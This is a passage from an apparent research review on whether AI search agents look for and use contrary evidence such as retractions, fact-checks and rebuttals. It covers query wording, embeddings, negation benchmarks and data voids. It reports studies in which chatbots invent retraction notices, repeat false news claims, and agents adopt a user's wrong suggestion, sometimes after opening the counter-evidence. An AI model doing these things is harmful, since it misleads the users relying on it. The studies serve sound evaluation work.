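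Asking a chatbot which references have been retracted is no substitute for looking them up. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on 132 publications. The list mixed retracted and sound papers by the anaesthesiology researcher Joachim Boldt with papers by other people called J. Boldt. The chatbots did not reliably identify the retracted papers, and they gave different answers to the same prompt.

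Models seem to report false retractions much less often than they miss real ones. In Thelwall's test on 34,070 articles, the offline models produced only 55 false claims of retraction when they had the full texts, compared with nearly 49,000 correct statements that a journal had not retracted the article. Some of the false claims included an invented retraction notice that gave a journal and reasons. A search on the publisher's site would expose these, so an agent should check any retraction it recalls from memory.

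### Chatbots and false news

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, attributed the increase to live web search, which led the chatbots to decline fewer questions but also to pick up falsehoods from the pages they found.

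A year later the company's researchers helped with a test that had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The questions were about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, such as the claim that Ukraine had damaged one of its own historic monasteries. NPR concluded that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well".

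In the same month, Full Fact (2026) came to a less favourable conclusion. It asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it had published its own checks, and multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. This is the most direct evidence that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show why the models got it wrong. A chatbot may have answered without searching, searched but missed the check, or found the check but relied on other pages.

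The two tests may have produced different results because they used different kinds of claims. Large propaganda campaigns attract news coverage as well as fact-checks, whereas a fake picture may be copied many times but fact-checked only once. This is a guess, because nobody has run the same models on both sets of questions.

Chatbots do better on settled public questions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked several models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the models repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. They did sometimes present old figures or policies as current, which is the same kind of mistake as citing a retracted paper. The newer page may not be labelled a correction, so adding "debunked" to a query would be a poor way to find it.

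A system that finds a fact-check may still not use it properly. In an older case, Full Fact reported in *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* that the voice assistant had credited false answers to fact-checking organisations. Amazon replied that its automated systems had failed to pull the right information in a very small number of cases, and that it had fixed them.

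According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on built-in knowledge scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 at assigning verdicts to claims. Reasoning added just 0.06, and built-in web search was not enough either. Giving the models a curated set of high-quality evidence improved their scores the most. This suggests that for many claims the main difficulty was finding the correction, and that a model that had it could often use it.

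### What an empty search can mean

When a disconfirming search finds nothing, the agent may be in one of three situations, and they call for different next steps.

| Situation | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A correction exists but ranks low | A failed replication that few later papers mention | Reformulate the query, or open the publisher's page for the original |
| A correction is in a registry that the web search missed | A retraction of an obscure paper | Look the paper up in the registry |
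| No correction exists | An article with faulty images on which the journal has not acted | Look for independent evidence on the claim, or abstain |

The Retraction Watch database is often the best place to start looking for retractions. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it identifies retracted biomedical papers better than PubMed or Web of Science, two of the main indexes of research. It has been free to use since 2023, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 68,000 records. An agent can look up a paper by its identifier, so the result doesn't depend on how a query is worded or how search results are ranked. Retractions are therefore one of the few kinds of correction that a developer could check for automatically, leaving the agent to search for harder cases. As the COVID-19 test showed, there is no equally complete registry for news or social media.

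Finding no correction in a registry is still only weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, as before, that 80% of an agent's drafts are true, and that 21.5% of the false ones have a correction. The second number is the PubPeer figure, which was not meant for this use. Even a perfect search, one that found every correction and never raised a false alarm, would increase the agent's confidence only from 80% to 84% when it found nothing. The increase should be smaller for recent papers. Three quarters of the retractions that Gao and colleagues studied came more than 423 days after publication, so the lack of a correction to a six-month-old paper is very weak evidence that its claims are true.

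If there is no correction, the agent could try to find the errors itself, but the available tests are discouraging. The research magazine Horizons reported that ChatGPT 4o-mini failed to recognise serious mistakes when researchers asked it to evaluate 217 high-profile articles, most of them retracted. Thelwall's models reported too many errors instead. When asked whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors", Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of them in every journal, and GPT OSS did so for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, only two of the alleged errors looked both serious and plausible. These are small or older models, and current ones are probably better. But an agent that treated every such finding as a rebuttal would reject nearly everything it read, so it would do better to look for other studies of the same question.

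## How does the wording of a query change what comes back?

Whether an agent finds an existing correction depends partly on how it words its query. Search engines match queries to pages mainly by shared words or by similar meaning, and many combine the two. Adding "debunked" to a query affects the two kinds of matching differently.

### Matching on words

A search that matches words gives a page a higher score the more of the query's words it contains. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, gives the example of "health benefits of coriander", which overlaps more with pages that contain the phrase "health benefits" than with pages that don't. Rare words usually count for more, because a word that appears on almost every page does little to tell pages apart. In a simplified version of a standard formula, TF-IDF, each query word that appears on a page adds

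weight = log₁₀(pages in the collection / pages containing the word).

Suppose a collection has a million pages. The word "weight" appears in 100,000 of them, "vinegar" in 10,000, and "debunked" and "retraction" in 1,000 each. The four words then have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3, respectively. Four invented pages would score as follows.

| Page | vinegar weight | vinegar weight debunked | vinegar weight retraction |
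|---|---|---|---|
| News article on the vinegar trial | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Critic's post that uses the word "debunked" | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Retraction notice for the trial | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Post debunking a different weight-loss claim | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Adding "debunked" to the query moves the critic's post to the top, but it also moves the post about a different claim above the retraction notice. That post never mentions vinegar, but it ranks higher because "debunked" is rare and so carries more weight. Real ranking formulas also depend on how often a word appears and how long the page is, but an agent that guesses the wrong term for a rejected claim can still push the right page down.

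Commercial engines now use language models to recognise synonyms, so small changes of wording may matter less than they used to. Stafford asked Google whether Sheffield was unsafe and whether it was safe, and each time the answer agreed with the question. Others who tried this saw no such difference.

### Matching on meaning

The second method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for texts. A model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar content. The engine computes a list for every page in advance, computes one for the query when it arrives, and returns the pages whose lists are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

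cos(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where *q* and *d* are the lists for the query and the page. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. With this method a query containing "withdrawn" can find a page that only uses the word "retracted". The search service whose logs Ning and colleagues studied works this way.

However, two texts can be close in meaning and still disagree. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) compares the statement "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" with two stored sentences. One paraphrases the statement, and the other repeats it but changes the number to 1,400. The sentence with the wrong number is at least as similar to the statement as the paraphrase is.

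Better training can't fully solve this as long as the engine ranks by cosine similarity. To retrieve contradictions, the engine would have to give the sentence with 1,400 a high score against both the original statement and its paraphrase. All three would then be close together, so the statement and its paraphrase would also score high against each other, even though they agree.

A query that states a search agent's draft answer may bring up pages that contradict it, which is useful to the agent. But adding "not" to the query may hardly change the results. The query "apple cider vinegar does not cause weight loss" could return much the same pages as "apple cider vinegar causes weight loss".

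### How well search models handle negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is a benchmark of document pairs that differ only by a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ranks the same document first for both queries scores zero, so a model that ignores negation can do worse than chance. Most of the models tested did no better than random ranking.

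Cross-encoders, which process the query and the document together instead of comparing two lists computed separately, did best. They are too slow to run on a whole collection, so engines use them to reorder a short list of results. A later replication, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), also tested language models that rank several documents at once. These improved on the earlier approaches by 20% but still did worse than people. Some newer embedding models had also improved.

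Training on examples of negation helps, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues also tested models on a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. Training on either this benchmark or NevIR did not reliably improve results on the other, and only a cross-encoder generalised between them. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negations into types and reports that models learned the NevIR task faster when their training data balanced those types.

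These benchmarks probably make the problem look worse than it is on the open web. A critic's article about the vinegar trial differs from a favourable one by much more than the word "not", so a search engine can use other words to tell them apart. Van den Elsen and colleagues also note that NevIR scores don't seem to correlate with ordinary measures of ranking quality. The results are a good reason not to rely on a negated query alone, but they don't show what adding "debunked" to a query would do.

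### Searching for contradictions directly

Instead of changing the query, a developer could change how the engine scores pages. Banerjee and Usbeck's system, MOLDCAST, describes each text with a set of learned "slots". For each slot *c*, a text has a commitment *a*, between 0 and 1, which indicates whether it fills the slot, and a value *v*, which is a short list of numbers. The clash between a query and a page is

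K(*q*, *d*) = average over slots of *a*(*q*) × *a*(*d*) × ‖*v*(*q*) − *v*(*d*)‖².

The clash is large when both texts fill a slot with different values. MOLDCAST ranks pages by cos(*q*, *d*) + αK(*q*, *d*), where the cosine favours pages on the same subject, K(*q*, *d*) is the clash and favours pages that disagree, and α sets the balance. The statement about 1,200 residents and its paraphrase can now both clash with the sentence about 1,400 without clashing with each other. Expanding the square turns the score into a single dot product of two lists of numbers, so a standard search index can apply it to every page.

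To test MOLDCAST, Banerjee and Usbeck took sentences from Wikipedia before and after a factual edit. They used a paraphrase of one version as the query and checked whether the search ranked the contradicting version above the paraphrased one. Cosine similarity did so for 1.2% of 3,932 queries, an earlier method called SparseCL for 12.1%, and MOLDCAST for 39.9%. When they replaced each query's learned numbers with an average, MOLDCAST still got 12.5% right, so not all of its success came from comparing the two texts.

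Under the same control, MOLDCAST kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over cosine similarity on three older benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the contradictions in two of them, and many of those contradictions were recognizable by their style. High scores there are therefore weak evidence that a method can find real rebuttals.

The Wikipedia test is narrower than its name suggests. 61% of its queries change a number, and only 1% add or remove a negation. MOLDCAST learned to recognise numbers by their form rather than their size, so it treats 6 as conflicting with 7 as much as with 90. If the draft answer is "6 to 8 kilograms", it might well favour a page that gives 1 kilogram, but it could also favour one that gives 7.45, which agrees with the draft. A retraction notice may not contain a different number at all.

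### What people find when they ask leading questions

Studies of people show how much a query's direction can matter on a real search engine. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote queries on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the queries leaned to one side, and query direction correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.24) with what people already believed. In a similar study on food and drink, only 8% said they had written their query to confirm a belief.

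Leung and Urminsky then assigned queries at random. For example, some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query they were assigned. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check that the search results caused this rather than the wording of the query, they showed another 251 people the same page of results under three different caffeine queries. The three groups' beliefs did not differ.

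In a study of 130 people, half wrote a second caffeine query after seeing the results of their first. Compared with searching once, this did not weaken the link between people's starting and final beliefs. Asking people before they searched to imagine using the opposite query worked better, reducing the gap in beliefs between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the results also worked. In another study, a custom search engine alternated between results for the person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the mixture finished with more favourable beliefs about caffeine than those who saw only their own results, and they found the results just as useful. These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. A language model may react to one-sided pages differently than people do, but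 an agent that enters a one-sided query into the same engine will get similar pages.

### Borrowing a claim's own words

A query can be one-sided without expressing an opinion if it repeats words that appear mostly in unreliable sources. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers also rated. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

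In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had recognized a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. A third experiment used the same articles three to six months later and found a similar effect, so the delay before fact-checks appear can't be the whole explanation.

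In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their queries returned at least one unreliable source in the top ten, compared with 21% of other queries. With the article itself excluded from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". That is a large difference for one extra word, but it comes from a single article, and people chose their own queries.

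Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 percentage points in the fifth experiment compared with 10.7 for false ones. This suggests that people often took search results as support whether or not the article was true, as an agent might after reading three results that repeat the same claim. In contrast, the 104 people in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found misleading videos less credible after searching. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because searching increased belief in Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, which was also about COVID-19.

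Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed 765 queries from the fifth experiment. Search sessions in which people recognised the false article had more queries on average than unsuccessful ones (1.82 against 1.53). Those queries also shared fewer words with the headline and returned results from sources with higher NewsGuard ratings.

They then tested something closer to what an agent does by having a small language model, Llama 3, write queries to check the same 17 false articles. The model saw either the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. Queries written from the full text led to slightly worse sources (an average rating of 94.1) than queries written from the headline and first paragraph (95.3). The versions that worked best borrowed the fewest words from the article.

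After a first query based on the full text, the model found sources with slightly higher reliability ratings when it rewrote the query from the titles and previews of all ten results (94.9) than when it also read the first paragraphs of the top two (94.2). The differences are tiny, perhaps because the articles were more than two years old and many unreliable pages had disappeared or dropped in the rankings. A high rating shows only that a source is generally reliable, not that the page rebuts the claim.

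In an experiment with 200 participants and fresh articles, Elsweiler and colleagues displayed search tips, such as using one's own words or reading all the results first. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sources. Queries that overlapped more with the headline still tended to return worse sources (a correlation of −0.26).

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues attribute results like those for "engineered famine" to data voids, search phrases for which little reliable material exists. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. The first page of results was mostly automatically generated pages from weather, property and directory sites, because there was little else to show. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), search engines at that time never told users that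 there was too little information. They were designed to return something, so an agent that receives five results shouldn't assume that any of them answers its query well.

Data voids can arise without manipulation, although people also fill them on purpose. In an expanded version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd list outdated terms as one type of data void, which forms when writers stop using a term long before the public stops searching for it. An agent that searches under a treatment's old name could therefore miss a correction that uses the new one.

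Search results can make a page look like it supports a rumour even when the page attributes the rumour properly. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, a false rumour blamed the left-wing movement Antifa. A Newsweek headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but the search results cut the headline off before the attribution. An agent that reads only titles and short previews could similarly mistake a rebuttal for support if the rebuttal states the false claim first.

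Data voids seem to be uncommon, even where one might expect them. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries shared on social media and estimated that 0.44% to 1.16% of the result pages were low-quality data voids. Google displayed a warning about unreliable results for at most 0.021% of the queries. By September 2024 the warnings had stopped appearing, although the results had hardly improved, so an agent can't count on the search engine to identify a data void.

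### When loaded wording finds the rebuttals

Searching with a claim's own vocabulary can also be the best way to find its critics. *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) studied searches about the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. In March 2021, 360 automated browsers in Ohio, California and London sent 11 queries to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Nine queries used insiders' phrases, such as "sharpie marker ballot arizona", and two were broader. Human coders then judged the news articles that appeared most consistently.

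The query "voter fraud 2020" returned the most articles supporting the claim on DuckDuckGo and Bing, and "dead votes 2020 elections" returned the most on Google. The team had expected the insiders' phrases to return more of these articles, but the slogan "stopthesteal" returned none. On Google, many of the phrases about specific incidents returned mainly articles that explained in detail why the allegations were false.

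There were exceptions in both directions. Searching for the title of a film promoting the fraud claim returned many supportive articles on Bing and DuckDuckGo, while "voter fraud 2020" returned almost only debunkings and fact-checks on Google. Results also depended on the engine. Of the articles that discussed the claim, 3% of those returned by Google supported it, compared with 6% on Bing and 12% on DuckDuckGo.

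De León and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but timing is a plausible one. By March 2021, journalists had spent four months writing about sharpie pens and burst pipes, and their rebuttals had to use those words. Few reliable writers had reason to use the phrase "engineered famine". A distinctive phrase is therefore useful if the claim is famous enough for critics to have quoted it, but risky if only its supporters use it. An agent usually can't tell in advance which is true, so it should search with and without the phrase.

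### When an agent's first results are one-sided

When agents in Ning and colleagues' logs narrowed a search, 78% of the new words in their queries had already appeared in pages they had retrieved. The share was 70% when they moved to another side of the topic and 21% when they nearly repeated a query. Most of these matching words were in the latest batch of results. An agent whose first results all support a claim may therefore carry the supporters' vocabulary into its next search, even when it is trying to search another side of the topic.

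Repeating a query with nearly the same wording is unlikely to help. On average, 78% of the documents returned by either of two nearly identical queries were returned by both. The overlap was 23% when the second query was narrower or broader than the first, and 7% when it moved to another side of the topic. With ten results per query, a near-repeat returns about one new document, a narrower or broader query about six, and a query on another side of the topic eight or nine. Yet in fact-finding sessions, near-repeats rose to 43% of all query changes by the ninth step.

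These figures come from an embedding search over fixed copies of the web, so a small change in wording might affect a live engine's results more. New documents may also support the same claim as the old ones. Still, an agent that gets the same pages twice should change what it is looking for instead of rewording the query.

Some borrowed words are useful, such as the names of the vinegar trial's authors, which a critic or a retraction notice would probably mention too. A phrase that praises or explains the claimed effect is more likely to lead back to its supporters. The agent could write one neutral query using only the user's original question, and another that combines the authors' names with "retraction". It could run these separately and alternate between their results, as Leung and Urminsky's search engine did, so that the first query doesn't fill the whole list.

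The agent could also ask for more results. About 92% of the logged sessions requested a fixed 1, 5 or 10 documents per query, and only 1.35% changed the number during the session. Since an embedding search places contradictions close to the claim, some may rank just below the top ten. The agent could request 50 results and use a language model to pick out those that disagree with its draft. The negation benchmarks suggest that language models are better suited to this than cosine similarity. Reading 50 previews takes more compute than reading five, and the extra results won't help if the search index contains no rebuttal.

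## Do search agents look for contrary evidence, and does telling them to help?

A well-worded query is only useful if the agent decides to look for contrary evidence. Search logs don't show how often agents do this, but two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by fixing the right answer in advance and observing how a model tests a wrong one. The first uses a number game, and the second small collections of invented documents.

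### Language models play Wason's game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's number task. The model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes three new numbers, is told whether they fit, and guesses again. This continues for 45 rounds, and the model is never told whether a guess is right. The starting numbers always fit at least four plausible rules, so the first guess is usually wrong.

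In one example, the starting set was 12, −36, −36, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal. It tried 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, learned that both fitted the rule, and kept its guess. Trying 2, 4, 6 would have refuted that guess.

A test is compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess, and incompatible if they don't. To count the two kinds, a second language model turned each guess into a short program, which then checked the next set of numbers. The measure of bias is

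I:C = incompatible tests in all games / compatible tests in all games,

counting each game only up to the first correct guess. A low ratio means that the model mostly tried numbers it expected to fit.

Three of the eleven models in the study are the same Qwen3 models with a reasoning mode switched on and off. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, and each played 80 games. Without special instructions, the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model ran more compatible tests. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. GPT-4o found it in 11%, but only in games where its first guess, made before any test, was already right.

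Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but other factors also matter. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of games with reasoning off and 41% with it on, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also got better at the game as their tests became more one-sided.

### Two prompts from human studies

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts adapted from experiments on people. Think-in-Opposites follows the training that Branchini and colleagues gave their participants and tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal uses "DAX" for sets that fit the rule and "MED" for sets that don't, and tells the model to work out both rules, so a set that fails the original rule is an example of the other one.

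In the six setups with reasoning, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% (55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal). The average ratio in these setups rose from 0.30 to 0.46 with Think-in-Opposites and 0.65 with Dual-Goal. The five setups without reasoning solved 19% of games without either prompt. Think-in-Opposites raised this to 25%, Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, and neither changed the ratio significantly.

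Running more incompatible tests didn't always help, either. In a follow-up, three Qwen3 models were given a list of candidate rules and told that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model solved 79% of games with or without it. Only the smallest model improved much, from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the list made the game so easy that the choice of tests mattered less.

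The paper also acknowledges Klayman and Ha's objection that a compatible test can sometimes refute a guess. Such refutations should have been uncommon in the game, because most of the hidden rules were broad, but they may be very common in web searches.

### Training a model to test this way

Developers might prefer a model that tests its guesses without being told to. To see whether this was possible, Jhaveri and colleagues had a teacher model play 1,600 practice games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. A student model then saw the same games with the ordinary prompt and learned to reproduce the teacher's 72,000 test turns. If *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the pieces of text in one of the teacher's turns, training minimised

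L = −Σᵢ log p(*y*ᵢ | ordinary prompt, game so far, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

This is imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded the student for its own successful games.

The test games used different rules from the practice games. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own prompted games, improved from 41% to 64%, about as much as it did with the prompt (61%). Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, improved from 21% to 35%, but that gain narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 59% when trained on the larger model's prompted games and 44% when trained on games the larger model played without the prompt, so some of the improvement came from having a better teacher.

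Some of the training carried over to the Blicket task, in which a machine switches on when the right objects are placed on it. The player must work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B had practised only with numbers, but its success rate rose from 57% to 77%. The prompt alone did better, at 86%. Qwen3-8B barely improved (32% to 34%).

In mathematics, by contrast, the smaller model gained more. Whenever a model got a competition problem wrong, it was told so and could try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025 and 40% of those in a second set, Beyond AIME. The untrained version solved 33% and 30%, respectively. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

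These results are good evidence that training can change how a model tests its guesses, and that the change can carry over to other tasks. They are much weaker evidence about search, because the number game involves no documents and no deliberate deception. In the mathematics test, the model is told that its answer is wrong, whereas a search agent would have to find that out itself.

### A user suggests the wrong answer

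*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, by Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services, adds documents that disagree with each other. A program generated 200 small worlds for this experiment, each with a question about invented people and things, such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents give the right answer, three give a wrong one, and the rest are unrelated. The right answer appears in first-hand records from the time and the wrong one in later attributions, so an agent that reads both has a reason to prefer the right one.

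The agent had eight actions. With each, it could either search by keyword, which returned up to three documents with short previews, or open a document in full. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user also named the wrong author, said they believed this was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

Xiao and Yu then recorded three stages:

1. whether at least one document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results;
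2. whether the agent opened at least one such document;
3. whether its final answer was right.

The program had labelled every document when it created the world, so the first two stages required no judgement. Other language models graded the answers. The tenth model, Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison, so the comparison covers the other nine. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without a suggestion to the result with the wrong one.

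| Model | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | +1.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | +2.0 |
| Opus 5 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | +2.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | −15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | −21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | −21.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | −34.0 |
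| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | −42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | −43.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost more than 40 points because they usually did not retrieve the counter-evidence. When they did, they nearly always opened it and seldom sided with the user. Sol opened counter-evidence in 66 runs with the wrong suggestion, and none of those runs ended in a wrong answer that named the suggested author.

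Qwen3-Next still retrieved the counter-evidence in most runs but didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened it nearly as often as before and still made more mistakes. After opening counter-evidence, MiniMax wrongly named the suggested author 45% of the time, compared with 23% when nobody had suggested anything.

The suggestion had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the data rule out a change of more than about five points in either direction. Some current models therefore already check a doubtful suggestion without special instructions, at least when the documents are short and easy to find.

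But the order of search results could still mislead these models. In a separate experiment, agents had only three actions, and the first page of results always contained one document supporting each answer. Listing the document supporting the wrong answer first made Opus 5 give that answer 26 percentage points more often than listing it second. The difference was 16.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 15 points for Sonnet 5. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the others.

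When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. This suggests that Opus 5's mistakes came from stopping too early. An agent may resist a user's suggestion and still accept the first result it reads.

### Biased searching or copied words?

The wrong suggestion changed the GPT-5.6 models' search queries. The share of queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The share of Luna's searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%.

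This looks like a search for support. But the search tool matched words, so any query with the wrong author's name would favour documents about that author, and an agent sincerely checking the suggestion might well have typed the name too. Xiao and Yu say their data can't separate the two explanations.

The design of the worlds probably made the copied name more harmful than it would be on the web. The documents for the two answers deliberately used different vocabularies, whereas a real correction usually names the claim it corrects. The 40-point loss therefore doesn't predict the loss in ordinary searches, although a similar problem could arise when a claim's critics and supporters use different words.

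The wrong answer also came from a user, so the agents may have treated the user as a reliable source or tended to agree with users, rather than sticking to a hypothesis. In another condition, agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, and no model showed a detectable loss of accuracy. But the people and events were invented, so the agents could only guess. A real draft answer is based on pages the agent has already read, and the agent may be much less likely to abandon it than a blind guess.

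### Telling agents to search against their answer

Xiao and Yu gave six of the models an extra instruction in runs where the user had suggested the wrong answer. The instruction was either to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis or to open a source for every candidate answer seen so far. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, from runs with the same wrong suggestion but no extra instruction.

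| Model | Search against: counter-evidence opened | Search against: accuracy | Open both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When told to search against the answer, Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next opened more counter-evidence, and their accuracy rose by about the same amount. The instruction to open both sides helped Luna and Sol less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate can follow it without searching further.

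GLM-5 gained 30.1 points from the instruction while opening almost no more counter-evidence than before. It was already finding and opening the right documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. The gain is also larger than the 21.2 points GLM-5 had lost when given the wrong suggestion, so the instruction seems to have fixed some mistakes unrelated to the user's suggestion. GLM-5 had declined to choose an answer in 22% of runs with the wrong suggestion, so part of the gain may have come from choosing an answer more often.

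MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. Both changes are too large to be chance. This may be because the instruction refers to the agent's own leading hypothesis, which may differ from the user's. If MiniMax had already settled on the right author, searching for evidence against that author would lead it to the three documents supporting the wrong one. The instruction would then have caused a false alarm. This is only a guess, but it would also explain why opening documents on both sides made MiniMax worse.

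Sonnet 4.6 had nothing to recover, and neither instruction changed its results detectably.

These results are encouraging for some models, but Xiao and Yu describe the tests as exploratory spot checks on selected models, and they tested the instructions only with wrong suggestions. Moving away from the user's answer could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, unless the agent had already rejected the suggestion. When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy without any extra instruction was 2 to 30.5 points higher than with no suggestion. An agent told to look for evidence against its answer might lose some of that benefit. Without testing the instructions on right suggestions too, nobody can say whether they improve accuracy across an ordinary mixture of right and wrong drafts.

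There is also no sign that the instruction made agents search more thoroughly than they normally would. It raised Sol's retrieval of counter-evidence to 74% and Qwen3-Next's to 76%, about the same as with no suggestion, but Luna's to only 56%. The instruction seems to have undone much of the harm from the wrong suggestion. The worlds may have left no room for further improvement, since all nine models retrieved counter-evidence in 75% to 80% of runs without a suggestion.

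### Longer documents bring more ways to fail

The documents in these worlds had a median length of 17 or 18 words, so they were trivial to read, and opening one took a single action. The nine-word previews often showed the author's name, so an agent could see the counter-evidence without opening the document. Real web pages should be harder to open and read.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested how a model's earlier wrong answer affects its next attempt. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 puzzle-like questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered from memory, then tried again with its own wrong answer in the conversation. In one part of the study, the models did no searching and were given passages that contained the right answer. Even then, a confident statement of the earlier error reduced the accuracy of Nemotron, one of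 four models tested, by 16.1 points. When the user insisted on the error, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6.

Further tests with Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents put a page with the right answer at the top of the first results, but the agents often didn't open it. Giving them the decisive passage directly worked better than giving them a neutral one, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. But Nemotron still used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs, which Xiao and Yu's three stages don't treat as a separate kind of failure. The exact figures are uncertain because these tests used only about 25 questions per model.

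In the same study, when searches returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. A longer list of results is of little help if the agent doesn't open or use what it finds.

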